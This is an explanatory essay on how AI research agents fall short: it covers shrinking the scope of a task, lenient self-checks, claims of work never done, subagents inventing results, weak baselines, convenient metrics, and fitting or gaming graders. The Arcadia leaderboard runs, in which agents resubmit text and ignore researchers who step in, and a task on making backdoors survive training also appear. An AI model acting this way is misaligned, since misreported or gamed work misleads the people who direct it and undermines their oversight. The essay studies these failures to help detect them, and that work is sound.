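An agent can shrink a project after an early success as easily as after a failure. In the personas run, the agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration, but it stopped exploring after 5. It had tried the first method quickly, seen some basic positive results, and disregarded the other two. It also gave up its planned headline claim, that trained traits would carry over to behaviours outside the training, after one early test found no effect.

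In the distribution-shift run, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It had tested them almost entirely on artificial shifts in the data. It then changed the question and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

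A small test can easily miss an approach that works. Suppose one of six approaches works and a quick test has a 30% chance of showing it. Even if the other five fail as they should, all six will look like failures 70% of the time. The agents also tended to begin with their most ambitious hypothesis. If the tests are too weak to support any hypothesis, an agent that works down the list will discard its best ideas first and settle on one of the least interesting.

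Both agents could run large experiments. Once the personas agent had settled on a negative finding, it replicated it on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters. When an AI reviewer asked for stronger evidence, the agent compared its method with a rival steering method on the same training budget and accepted that the result overturned the paper's main claim. This was good practice, but the agent spent the effort on a claim it had already chosen, whereas it had dropped a more ambitious claim after only a small test. In the extra day it did make one more serious attempt, a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

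When criticized, the agents also usually added caveats or narrowed the claim until the evidence covered it. The criticism came from a reviewing agent that the researchers provided, which saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, and many of its objections matched those the human graders later made. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. A narrower claim may be more accurate, but it doesn't answer the director's original question.

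The researchers read the raw model calls and the code and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. They found five cases in which subagents, to which the main agent had delegated work, made up or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five. Some of the researchers' collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking, since it is an easy way to finish a paper. That seems to stretch the term too far, because a weak negative paper would not have scored well, and the agents' own reviewers repeatedly told them so.

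The researchers repeated the distribution-shift question, but not the personas question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness to check whether the first harness had caused the failures. This agent found and used a dataset with a real shift, a clear improvement. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding honestly. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money was gone. The main experiments were again too small.

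These results come from two questions and five runs, including two pilots, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail in this way. The graders had co-written the evaluation, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. The task also required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure, which may have encouraged it to present failed experiments as a negative result. In the first harness, a bug forced 14 restarts in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers doubt that this changed the outcome, because the two papers had similar faults despite the difference in restarts.

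### When the instructions state every condition

Lee and colleagues largely removed loose instructions as an excuse for this. An agent asked for a good enough paper, or asked an open question, has to decide for itself what would satisfy the request. But for each of their 15 tasks, a specification stated the research direction, what had to stay the same as in the original paper, what the agent could vary, what would count as success, which files to deliver and what conduct was required. The graders applied only conditions that the agent had been able to read.

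Scientists who had worked on the original papers proposed the research directions. An AI agent drafted the specifications and grading rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. In a task about choosing which measurements to take next, the draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version required a large speedup on at least four, defined as reaching the baselines' final error with at most half the measurements. Another specification, for a simulation of plasma on a quantum computer, prohibited a tempting simplification that would remove the effect under study.

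Lee and colleagues also set no time limit, provided the original code and data, and ran six of the tasks on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. If an agent stopped before it judged its submission complete, they restarted it in the same workspace, up to five times.

None of the 135 submissions met all three requirements, which were to be honest, contain everything required and achieve the scientist's success conditions. Of the 135, 114 failed the integrity check, only one was complete, and none met all of the scientist's conditions. The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code or protocol (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of completed work that the agent had not done (68). Some submissions had more than one of these failures.

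The last of these is a false report, but it often results from scope reduction, since an agent that claims work it never did has done less than it claims. The figure of 68 doesn't measure scope reduction, because an agent may forget a run or lose track of which version of the code produced a result without having chosen to do less.

One failed item was enough to fail a submission. Under a looser rule that required 90% of the integrity items, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 of its 15 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 9 each. The other six agents still passed on none, so the strict pass mark can't explain their results.

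The 83 submissions that missed the scientific targets are weak evidence of substitution, because no one had solved these problems before and some of the targets may be impossible to meet. Better evidence comes from the 120 submissions that failed requirements about the method or protocol, which concern how the agent did the work and depend much less on luck.

GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times and was also one of the nine models tested. Lee and colleagues compared its grades with the scientists' opinions of papers by three of the other models. The grader and the scientists agreed in all 41 judgements of whether a paper had met its research direction. This supports the finding that agents fell short of what the scientists wanted. It gives weaker support to the integrity results, because the scientists weren't asked directly about integrity, and it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra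 graded its own papers leniently.

### What the trajectories show

To learn why the submissions failed, Lee and colleagues examined 64 trajectories for three behaviours. They found lenient self-verification in 58, meaning that the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. Insufficient backtracking, or leaving a recognised shortfall unfixed, appeared in 34, and self-directed scope reduction appeared in 21.

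Claude Opus 5 first read the trajectories and proposed cases, and three of the researchers then checked every verdict. They agreed immediately on 156 of the 192 verdicts and settled the other 36 by discussion. Deciding whether an agent has replaced the work or adapted it evidently takes judgement, even with a full specification.

The paper says that the 64 trajectories span all nine agents, but its list of cases covers only seven, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It also says that the trajectories came from 105 submissions, although the benchmark has 135. Seven agents with 15 submissions each would make 105, so the researchers probably did the audit before adding the two newest models. The table below shows the number of listed cases for each model alongside its integrity results.

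| Model | Submissions that passed the integrity check, of 15 | Trajectories audited | Lenient self-verification | Insufficient backtracking | Scope reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
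| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The rate of one in three describes the seven older agents. The missing models include GPT-6 Astra, which has by far the best integrity results, so the rate may well overstate the problem for that model.

In one of the clearest examples, Claude Opus 4.8 had to adapt a method for simulating quantum systems to a computer whose qubits can interact only with their neighbours. It was supposed to run four test problems on each of two qubit layouts, eight runs in all. The agent ran two of the problems on the first layout and found that the restriction added no operations. It argued that the same must hold for the other two, "whose full runs are the most expensive", and skipped them. It then edited the script that collected the results so that figures from an equivalent run filled the gaps.

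More than 600 steps later, the agent checked whether its work was complete. The check listed all eight combinations but looked for results only from the second layout. It found all four of those results, and the agent marked both layouts as passed on every problem. By then the paper's table of costs had a row for each of the eight combinations.

The agent's argument may be correct, and the agent recorded the substitution in its log of attempts. Lee and colleagues object that the specification required executed runs and the records to prove them, and the agent supplied reasoning in place of two runs. The reduction is small, but it shows the full sequence, in which demanding work leads to a substitute and then to a check that no longer covers the original work.

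Some of the 21 cases are milder still. In the task about choosing measurements, the specification called for ten repetitions of each method with different random seeds, and the same model ran one of the baselines only once. That baseline was a fixed grid with no randomness, so nine more runs would have given identical results. The audit counts this as scope reduction because the instruction said ten, though many directors would have approved the change at once. The total therefore mixes harmless reductions with harmful ones, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 21 altered a conclusion.

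The audit also leaves out some work that went missing by accident. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the runs included only one setting. The agent then built its completion check from the script's list of runs, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues use this as an example of lenient self-verification. A director would lose the same four runs whether the omission was accidental or deliberate, and asking the agent about its intentions would not recover them.

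In 15 of the 21 cases of scope reduction, the audit also recorded insufficient backtracking. The rate of scope reduction seems to depend on the task. One task asked agents to bring several algorithms for learning reusable image patterns into a single mathematical framework, and five of the six audited attempts at it involved scope reduction. These five include the only cases from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three other tasks had five audited attempts each, and none of those attempts involved scope reduction. The model probably affects the rate too, but the sample is too small and uneven to separate its effect from the task's.

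### Inability, poor judgement or stopping early

Loose instructions don't account for these substitutions. Lee and colleagues stated their conditions in full and still found unauthorised changes. The other two studies left much more open, but their agents also ignored some explicit instructions. Lossfunk's plan named the tree search that its agents ignored. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to explore for 48 hours before they started writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The researchers report that the agents acknowledged their rules on exploration time and later ignored them.

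The three studies show only that a complete specification isn't enough to prevent substitution. It may still reduce it. None of the studies gave agents the same task in both a loose and a complete version, and their rates can't be compared because each study counted different things.

The simplest explanation is that the agent can't get the requested method to work, so it uses one that does. At Lossfunk, the agent's first version of the planner was slow and contained mathematical errors. The audit is also consistent with this explanation. The three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, reduced the scope in 12 of 17 trajectories, and they also did worst on the scientists' requirements. The other four models reduced the scope in 9 of 47. However, the models differ in training as well as ability, and they did not all have the same tasks in the sample.

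Inability does not explain other cases well. Claude Opus 4.8 had already run the same layout on two other problems, so nothing suggests that it could not have run the two missing quantum simulations. In the shadow evaluations, the research was poor even though the agents completed all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and the repair of broken GPU environments. Before seeing the results, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve, which did not happen.

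Poor judgement explains more of what happened there. The agents had to decide how much evidence was enough to drop an idea, and they required very little. The reviewing agents identified the hand-picked examples that the human graders would later condemn, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents they reviewed gave all the complaints similar weight. When three outside reviewing tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient. The researchers disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or a fixation on the first approach.

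Agents may also misjudge time. The researchers conjecture that models learn from human data how much work fits in an hour, even though an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. This would help explain why an agent with days left hurries, and might also explain why Lossfunk's agent treated a long training run as a fault.

Both agents in the shadow evaluations stopped early. The personas agent used just over a third of its credit for model calls, and the other used about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its credit on the same question but also ended with experiments that were too small, so spending more credit doesn't help if it goes to more small tests.

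Lee and colleagues found little sign that longer runs were better. They measured association with Somers' D, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated, 1 when they always rank cases in the same order, and −1 when they always rank them in the opposite order. Across an agent's runs on different papers, the association between running time and items passed was −0.02 for integrity and −0.06 for the scientist's requirements, both indistinguishable from zero. Harder papers may take longer and also produce worse results, which could hide a real benefit of extra time. Still, the comparison shows that one can't judge a submission by how long the agent worked on it.

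Agents may stop with time remaining because they wrongly judge their work to be finished. The restarts in *Into the Unknown* ended when the agent judged its submission complete, and agents checked their own work too leniently in nearly all of the audited trajectories.

Agents seem to leave the requested work because they can't do it or because it takes too many resources, but poor judgement seems to better explain why they don't return to it. To test this, researchers could give an agent a full specification and a time limit too short for the largest run, wait until it switched to a smaller version, and then raise the limit and tell the agent. If the agent went back to the original run, directors could prevent many reductions by setting more generous limits. If it carried on with the smaller version, the harness would need to keep a list of postponed work and prevent the agent from finishing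 while anything remained on it.

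## Easier benchmarks, weaker baselines and convenient metrics

An agent can run a full-scale experiment without bugs and still answer an easier question than the one the director asked. It can test the method on an easy benchmark, compare it with a weak baseline, or choose a metric that happens to favour the method. A reviewer who checks only for skipped runs or smaller models will miss these substitutions.

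### How correct code can support a wrong conclusion

Suppose an agent tests a steering vector and finds that, with it active, a model keeps its correct answers in 70% of cases when a user objects. The agent compares this with a one-line prompt that it wrote and never revised, which scores 60%. An hour spent improving the prompt would have raised its score to 74%.

| Prompt used as the baseline | Steering | Prompting | Steering's lead |
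|---|---|---|---|
| One line, untuned | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Tuned on separate questions | 70% | 74% | −4 points |

The two comparisons use almost identical code, and every number in both is accurate, but the director would draw opposite conclusions from them. Testing on ten times as many questions would narrow the margin of error around the 10-point lead, but it wouldn't show that a better prompt wins by 4 points.

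An agent can end up with a weak baseline without intending to mislead. For example, a new method that uses a steering vector needs tuning before it works at all, while a baseline that uses a prompt does something at the first attempt, so most of the effort goes into the new method. Human researchers have the same problem. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) notes that earlier work has repeatedly shown that apparent improvements can depend on weak or poorly tuned baselines.

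An easy benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) tends to hide differences between methods. If the model rarely gives way on the chosen questions, steering might score 97% and both prompts 96%. The agent could truthfully report that steering works almost perfectly and that the choice of prompt hardly matters, but neither finding would hold on harder questions. The metric can matter as much as the data, as the Llama 3.2 results in the first section showed.

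### Four tests of two 2025 systems

An agent might choose badly because it favours whatever makes its result look good, or because it is careless. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests that help distinguish the two. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task and produce a paper. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models now well behind the frontier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents. Researchers could still use the test designs on newer systems.

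The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. A system has to devise a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems choose easier benchmarks. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and shuffled the list for every run. Each system had to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was a "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels and 15.9% from the hardest. Without the previous scores, the figures were 18.0% and 23.3%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

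Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. Removing the previous scores barely changed this rate (79.6%).

The AI Scientist's preference for easy datasets looks like bias, but the test has weaknesses. Only 350 of the system's 1,000 research ideas named any datasets. The system chose datasets before running any experiments, so it can't have picked them because its own method had done well on them. It was also instructed to explain how its choice suited its algorithm's strengths, which is close to being told to pick favourable datasets.

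Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect rule would score only about 80% or 70%. A system that scored much higher might have seen the flipped labels in advance. Neither system peeked at the test data in any of its 20 runs. Kasirzadeh (2025) says in a talk about this work, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that such systems do peek, but the paper's results don't support that.

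Some scores did exceed the ceiling, but for a different reason. In five of its runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it created, and three of those runs scored 100%. Agent Laboratory changed its data in two runs. It logged faster training or prototyping as the reason in one of them, and neither paper mentioned the change. The test for leakage therefore found several cases of proxy substitution, some of them undisclosed.

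**Metric misuse.** Here the systems had two equally sensible measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences that contain more kinds of shape:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢaᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, and aᵢ is 1 if the system classified it correctly and 0 if not. The other measure counts colours instead of shapes. The researchers could make either measure lower than the other by mislabelling 30% of the test sequences with the most shapes or the most colours. When they mislabelled the colour-rich sequences, a simple method scored 66.6% on the shape measure and 61.6% on the colour measure. An AI agent could make its results look better by reporting only the higher figure.

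Luo and colleagues found no evidence of this. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse result. When they listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither, instead using something else, such as its training loss or a metric it had devised. The instructions had asked for "evaluation metrics like" these two, so it is debatable whether this broke the instructions.

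**Selection after the fact.** This test found the clearest bias. Both systems try several experiments, and a component of the system chooses which one to develop or report. That component can see the test scores, which researchers should keep back until the end. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their scores on the training data and on validation data, a separate set for comparing versions before the final test. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score and vice versa. A component that ignored test scores would choose as before. These are the choices over 200 trials, in per cent:

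| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

Picking the version with the best test score inflates the reported result, even when each run is done correctly. Suppose the agent tries ten versions of the steering method, each with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each on a separate set of 200 questions. Chance will typically move a score by about 3 points, and the highest of the ten scores will be about 75% on average. If the agent reports only that version, steering will seem to beat the tuned prompt, which scores 74%.

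This bias depends on the harness as well as the model, since the harness shows test scores to the component that makes the selection. Withholding the scores would prevent the bias, but it wouldn't stop a system from choosing the first four datasets on a list, which seems to be carelessness.

### Metrics and baselines in 800 research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of more recent models. It introduces AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks drawn from published research in seven scientific fields. In 70 open-ended tasks, the agent received a summary of what scientists already believed and a question they had left unresolved, and had to choose the data, method and measure itself. The other 30 gave it a target, such as a published best result or a score it could compute. Eight pairings of model and harness attempted each task once, with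 about four hours per attempt, producing 800 trajectories.

Experts read trajectories and grouped the faults they saw into 45 failure patterns. An AI judge then labelled all 800. Four of the patterns concern the choices in this section:

| Pattern | Share of the 800 analyses | Lowest and highest rates among the eight pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Metric misalignment: the measure does not reflect the research objective | 68.1% | 64–74% |
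| Circular validation: testing a model on its own synthetic output, or relying on a shortcut | 69.0% | 64–74% |
| Missing strong baselines or ablations | 46.8% | 36–64% |
| Fitting the grader or leaking test data | 10.1% | 2–17% |

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. The study doesn't report missing baselines separately, so the share of analyses with that fault alone is at most 46.8%.

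In one of the paper's forecasting tasks, the model MiniMax M3 compared a simple tree-based method with a neural network, but gave only the tree-based method past values of the quantity being forecast. It reported an error of 5.95% for the tree-based method and 48.79% for the network, and concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. Its own analysis then found that the value from an hour earlier was the strongest predictor. The comparison therefore showed mainly that past values are useful, and little about the relative merits of the two methods.

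A convenient metric can also make a failure look like a success. DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two systems for detecting objects in images, using a standard score that runs from 0 to 1. The systems scored 0.015 and 0.150, and its report described this as a 9.8-fold improvement. The arithmetic is right, but a usable detector scores well above 0.5, so both had failed. Fei and colleagues class this as overclaiming, but the ratio is also a convenient metric because it makes the result look far better than either score does.

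In circular validation, the agent builds the answer into the test. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers to compare how well private buyers and cooperatives included them. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.90 for cooperatives, built in other differences, and then found a gap in inclusion. The statistics were careful, and the agent admitted the problem in its own review. But its settings made the gap almost inevitable, so the director learned nothing new about farmers. Fei and colleagues put this run under a different heading, "honest but hollow".

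### How far to trust the rates

The judge was an agent running Claude Opus 5. It could read each run's code, logs, data and report, and could repeat short calculations. To validate it, three experts labelled 50 of the trajectories and refined the definitions over five rounds. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.85 among the experts. On individual patterns, it was 0.75 between the judge and the experts, and 0.53 between the experts and a model that read only the transcript in a single call. About 85% of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts had labelled.

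This is fairly good agreement, but it is an average over all 45 patterns, and Fei and colleagues don't report agreement on metrics or baselines separately. The experts had also refined the definitions on the same 50 trajectories, so the judge might do worse on others.

Quotas probably push the rates up. An automatic check normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 issues, and the judge then had to submit a new one with at least five more issues. This will tend to make a judge list small faults along with serious ones. A later step could leave an issue without a label, but the average trajectory still had about 16 established failures.

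Another problem with the figure for metric misalignment is that, on the open-ended tasks, the instructions told the agent to use the source paper's own quantity but didn't name it. In one example, the paper had measured prediction error, but Claude Sonnet 5 compared digital technology adoption among British firms of different sizes, and the judge marked this as misaligned. Fei and colleagues describe the pattern as replacing the required metric with one the agent can hit, but an agent that wasn't told the metric and guessed wrong has, at most, filled a gap in its instructions badly.

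So the 68.1% is evidence that agents often measure something other than what the researcher wanted when nobody tells them what to measure. It doesn't measure how often they knowingly chose an easy metric. The rate varies little between models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fault in 64% of its runs and the much smaller GPT-5 mini in 71%, which suggests that switching to a stronger model would not help researchers much.

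### When the director names the metric

Naming the metric in the instruction can keep an agent from choosing a more convenient one, but optimising the named metric can also go wrong. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was designed to measure when people or machines optimise it as a target.

The reason is easiest to see if one splits a score into two parts:

score = quality + everything else that moves the score

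A benchmark score depends partly on the quality of the work and partly on luck, quirks of the test questions and flaws in the scoring program. When nobody is trying to raise the score, these other factors may have little effect, and a higher score usually means better work. An agent that keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that improve the work and some that only benefit from the other factors. If the second kind is easier to find, it will account for most of the increase.

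On AutoResearchEval's 30 tasks with a target, Fei and colleagues report that the failure takes the form of fitting the grader. One agent was supposed to learn from data how an equation behaves, but it noticed that the task description gave the exact solution and submitted that without using the data. Another was supposed to search for a good way to correct errors in a quantum computer, but it submitted a stored answer with the real search switched off. A third queried the scoring service 128 times to find the settings that scored best on the hidden test data.

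These cases show that naming a metric doesn't guarantee the intended work, but we can't tell how common the problem is on such tasks because Fei and colleagues give only the overall rate of 10.1%, or 81 trajectories. The rate on tasks with a target would be at most 34%, if all 81 came from the 240 trajectories on those tasks. The tasks with a target also cover different fields from the open-ended ones, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of naming a metric.

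An agent can also neglect the named metric in favour of easy progress. In another AutoResearchEval task, the score was the average of six subproblems. The agent beat the reference on four, but a score of −12.1 on one subproblem pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this subproblem as the main obstacle, tried once to improve it and gave up. It then spent its remaining effort on a subproblem where it already beat the reference, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79 but the average only to −1.96. Fei and colleagues classify this under missing baselines, so they evidently use that label more broadly than its name suggests.

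An agent that optimises a score too hard may still do good work. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on a task from a working product, an app that checks Quran recitations. The agents had to identify the verses in an imperfect speech transcript and split the text by verse. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments, with instructions to keep any change that improved the score.

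Both agents reached the same general algorithm. Claude Code then stopped early, with an average error score of 0.078, while Codex got its error down to 0.007, largely by memorising answers for individual recordings. Codex's three solutions contained between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

In a second study, the researchers added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped memorising and lost its lead on the score that the agents were optimising. On the held-out data, however, its general method had a lower error than Claude Code's (0.085 against 0.121), although it failed to reject one recording that wasn't a recitation. The researchers made all four changes at once, so the study can't show which of them stopped the memorising.

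*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a similar fixation on the metric in commercial systems. Reporting several metrics, explaining why each mattered to users, and having a person check the work between runs all reduced the problem, but none solved it. The agent never questioned the metric, partly because the harness was designed to let it change how it trained the model but not how the system evaluated the result.

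### Three runs with a leaderboard

In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, let groups of four to six Claude agents compete on a named metric. Each group worked on a single task, usually for about 16 hours. The harness scored every submission against a held-out metric and posted the result on a leaderboard, and the agents could read one another's submissions. A run produced a couple of hundred submissions, which made it hard for a researcher to judge how the work was going.

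The team therefore used check-ins. Partway through a run, they copied the agent's conversation and, in the copy, asked the agent about its goal. A second model then rated the agent from 0 (purely pursuing the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the outcome the researchers intended).

The first task was to teach a model invented concepts, each combining attributes such as a colour, an animal and a shape, without making the model less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that some agents had spent part of the run just trying to raise their scores. One dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another began optimising directly against the held-out metric. A third decided that the metric was mostly noise and submitted at least ten near-identical entries in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance. The team didn't think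 this had spoiled the run as a whole.

The second task was to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The metric saturated at once because submissions reached the top of the scale, so it could no longer separate good methods from better ones. The agents then designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor survive. The team judged this by far the most successful of the three runs. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new group also noticed that the metric was saturated and built harder tests.

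The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers are picking up their opinions from Claude. Language models scored the post. After about 150 submissions it had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the scoring was noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score. The researchers stepped in and asked for better research, but the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt with a different model, more time and no interventions had a similar outcome.

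Check-ins also revealed good work that the researcher had missed. In the second attempt at the blog post, one agent restarted with an empty context and began collecting new data. When it then lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to trying to raise its score. This suggests that the competition had a strong influence, though one agent's behavior isn't conclusive evidence.

A check-in depends on the agent's own account of its work, and the team warn that an agent may lie. The ratings are more convincing when the submissions support them, as the run of near-identical entries did. The blog post may also be an unusually bad case, because the instructions fixed the conclusion in advance, and the team suspect that this made the agents more willing to game the score.

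### How much Goodhart's law explains

Goodhart's law fits the memorised verses and the repeated submissions well, because in both cases the agent found a way to raise the score other than by improving quality. Submitting repeatedly is like choosing the highest-scoring of ten equally good steering methods, except that the agent knew it was relying on luck.

The law doesn't explain why Agent Laboratory preferred the first items on a list, since that preference had nothing to do with the score. It also doesn't explain why an agent would keep refining a subproblem it was already winning when it could have gained more elsewhere. In that case, an agent that followed the score more closely would have done better.

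The law also doesn't apply well when the director leaves the metric open, because the agent has no target to exploit. The agent can instead choose a measure that is easy to compute or that its method is bound to do well on, as in the simulated comparison of private buyers and cooperatives. If the director does name a metric, the agent may score well on it without achieving what it was meant to measure.

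In Arcadia's backdoor run, the agents did their best work once the metric had stopped being useful. The team's interpretation is that the agents couldn't follow the task as written and were therefore free to pursue its purpose. But the agents still had metrics they had built themselves. They also knew exactly what the researchers wanted, a backdoor that survives further training, and could easily see how to test for that more rigorously. The agents writing the blog post had no such test of whether their evidence was good. This suggests that a clear purpose matters more than the absence of a score, although the evidence comes from one task and one repeat. A better test would give several groups the same task and purpose, some with a working metric, some with a saturated one and some with none.

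A held-out test protects against gaming only while the agent can't learn from its results. Arcadia's agents couldn't see the test data, but they could see the score of every submission on the leaderboard. The agent that queried its scoring service 128 times had the same advantage. With enough feedback, an agent can fit a hidden test almost as easily as a visible one, so to get a reliable final score, a director needs a test whose scores the agent doesn't see until it has finished.

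## Why substitutions are hard to notice in the results

A substitution usually leaves a clear record, but in files that the director has little reason to open. Suppose the agent in the steering example plans to tune the baseline prompt, runs short of time and uses its first draft. The code contains only that draft, and the log shows that the agent never tried another. But the agent writes the report from its plan, so the director reads a clear account of the experiment they wanted, with a tuned prompt described in the methods section and real numbers in the results.

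### Reports of the intended experiment

Mismatches like this were common in the 800 research runs of AutoResearchEval. The AI judge that Fei and colleagues used found these failures of reporting and self-review:

| Failure | Share of the 800 analyses |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a critical flaw in its own work but keeps the conclusion | 82.5% |
| The report claims success and buries negative results | 78.1% |
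| The method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code differs from the method in the report | 72.1% |
| The report omits critical limitations | 62.2% |
| No run supports a claim in the report | 60.5% |

According to Fei and colleagues, agents often write up the work they meant to do, while the files that contradict the report sit in the same directory. The agent already has the ability to catch the error, since it produced both the report and the files and only has to compare them. They therefore doubt that stronger models will solve the problem. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight pairings of model and harness, but the rate of invented results varied widely, from 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. A director who switches to a better model can expect fewer made-up numbers, but perhaps just as many conclusions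 that the experiment doesn't support.

The judge's quota of issues probably inflates these rates too. The 82.5% figure needs particular caution because it measures one of the patterns that the researchers treat as less certain, since labelling them requires judging the agent's reasoning. Every agent also had to finish by reviewing its own report, which gave it a chance to list flaws and then ignore them. The 72.1% figure is probably firmer, because anyone can compare the code with the description, though a mismatch between them need not change the conclusion.

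### What reviewers miss without the files

Fei and colleagues also tried a simpler judge that read only the transcript, which gives an idea of how much the files matter. It found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had labelled, compared with 80.7% for the judge that could open every file. About 30% of the failures it reported did not match the experts' labels, roughly twice the better judge's rate. The files may not explain the whole difference, because the better judge also had a detailed rubric and could run code, while the simpler one answered in a single call. But even the simpler judge saw more than most directors do, since a transcript records the agent's steps and a report only summarises them.

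Luo and colleagues tested what a reviewer can learn from the paper alone. They took projects by the two AI research systems they had studied and assembled 200 for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had to say whether each project had the fault. It did this once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code. The table gives the percentage of projects it flagged:

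| Fault | Faulty projects, paper only | Sound projects, paper only | Faulty projects, all files | Sound projects, all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Metric misuse | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Selection after the fact | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |
| All four | 47.0 | 44.3 | 78.3 | 30.0 |

The reviewer was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about as often as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time with all the files. A stronger model would probably do better with the files, but it may not gain much from the paper alone. If an agent tried five experiments and the paper mentions only one, even a very skilled reviewer couldn't tell from the paper that the other four were run.

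Detection was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the reviewer knew which fault to look for and had rules for recognising it. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare in the real projects, so the researchers added them by hand. For leakage, they also edited the logs to match, and a real log may be less complete.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem outside the experiment, where fewer than half of all projects are likely to have any particular fault. If 100 of 1,000 projects had the fault, the reviewer with all the files would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the other 900. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct, and someone would have to read the files to find out which.

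### How often coding agents oversell their work

These experiments used assigned tasks, and agents might behave differently when they work for someone who reads and answers their messages. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 sessions from real use. Over half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding agent sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

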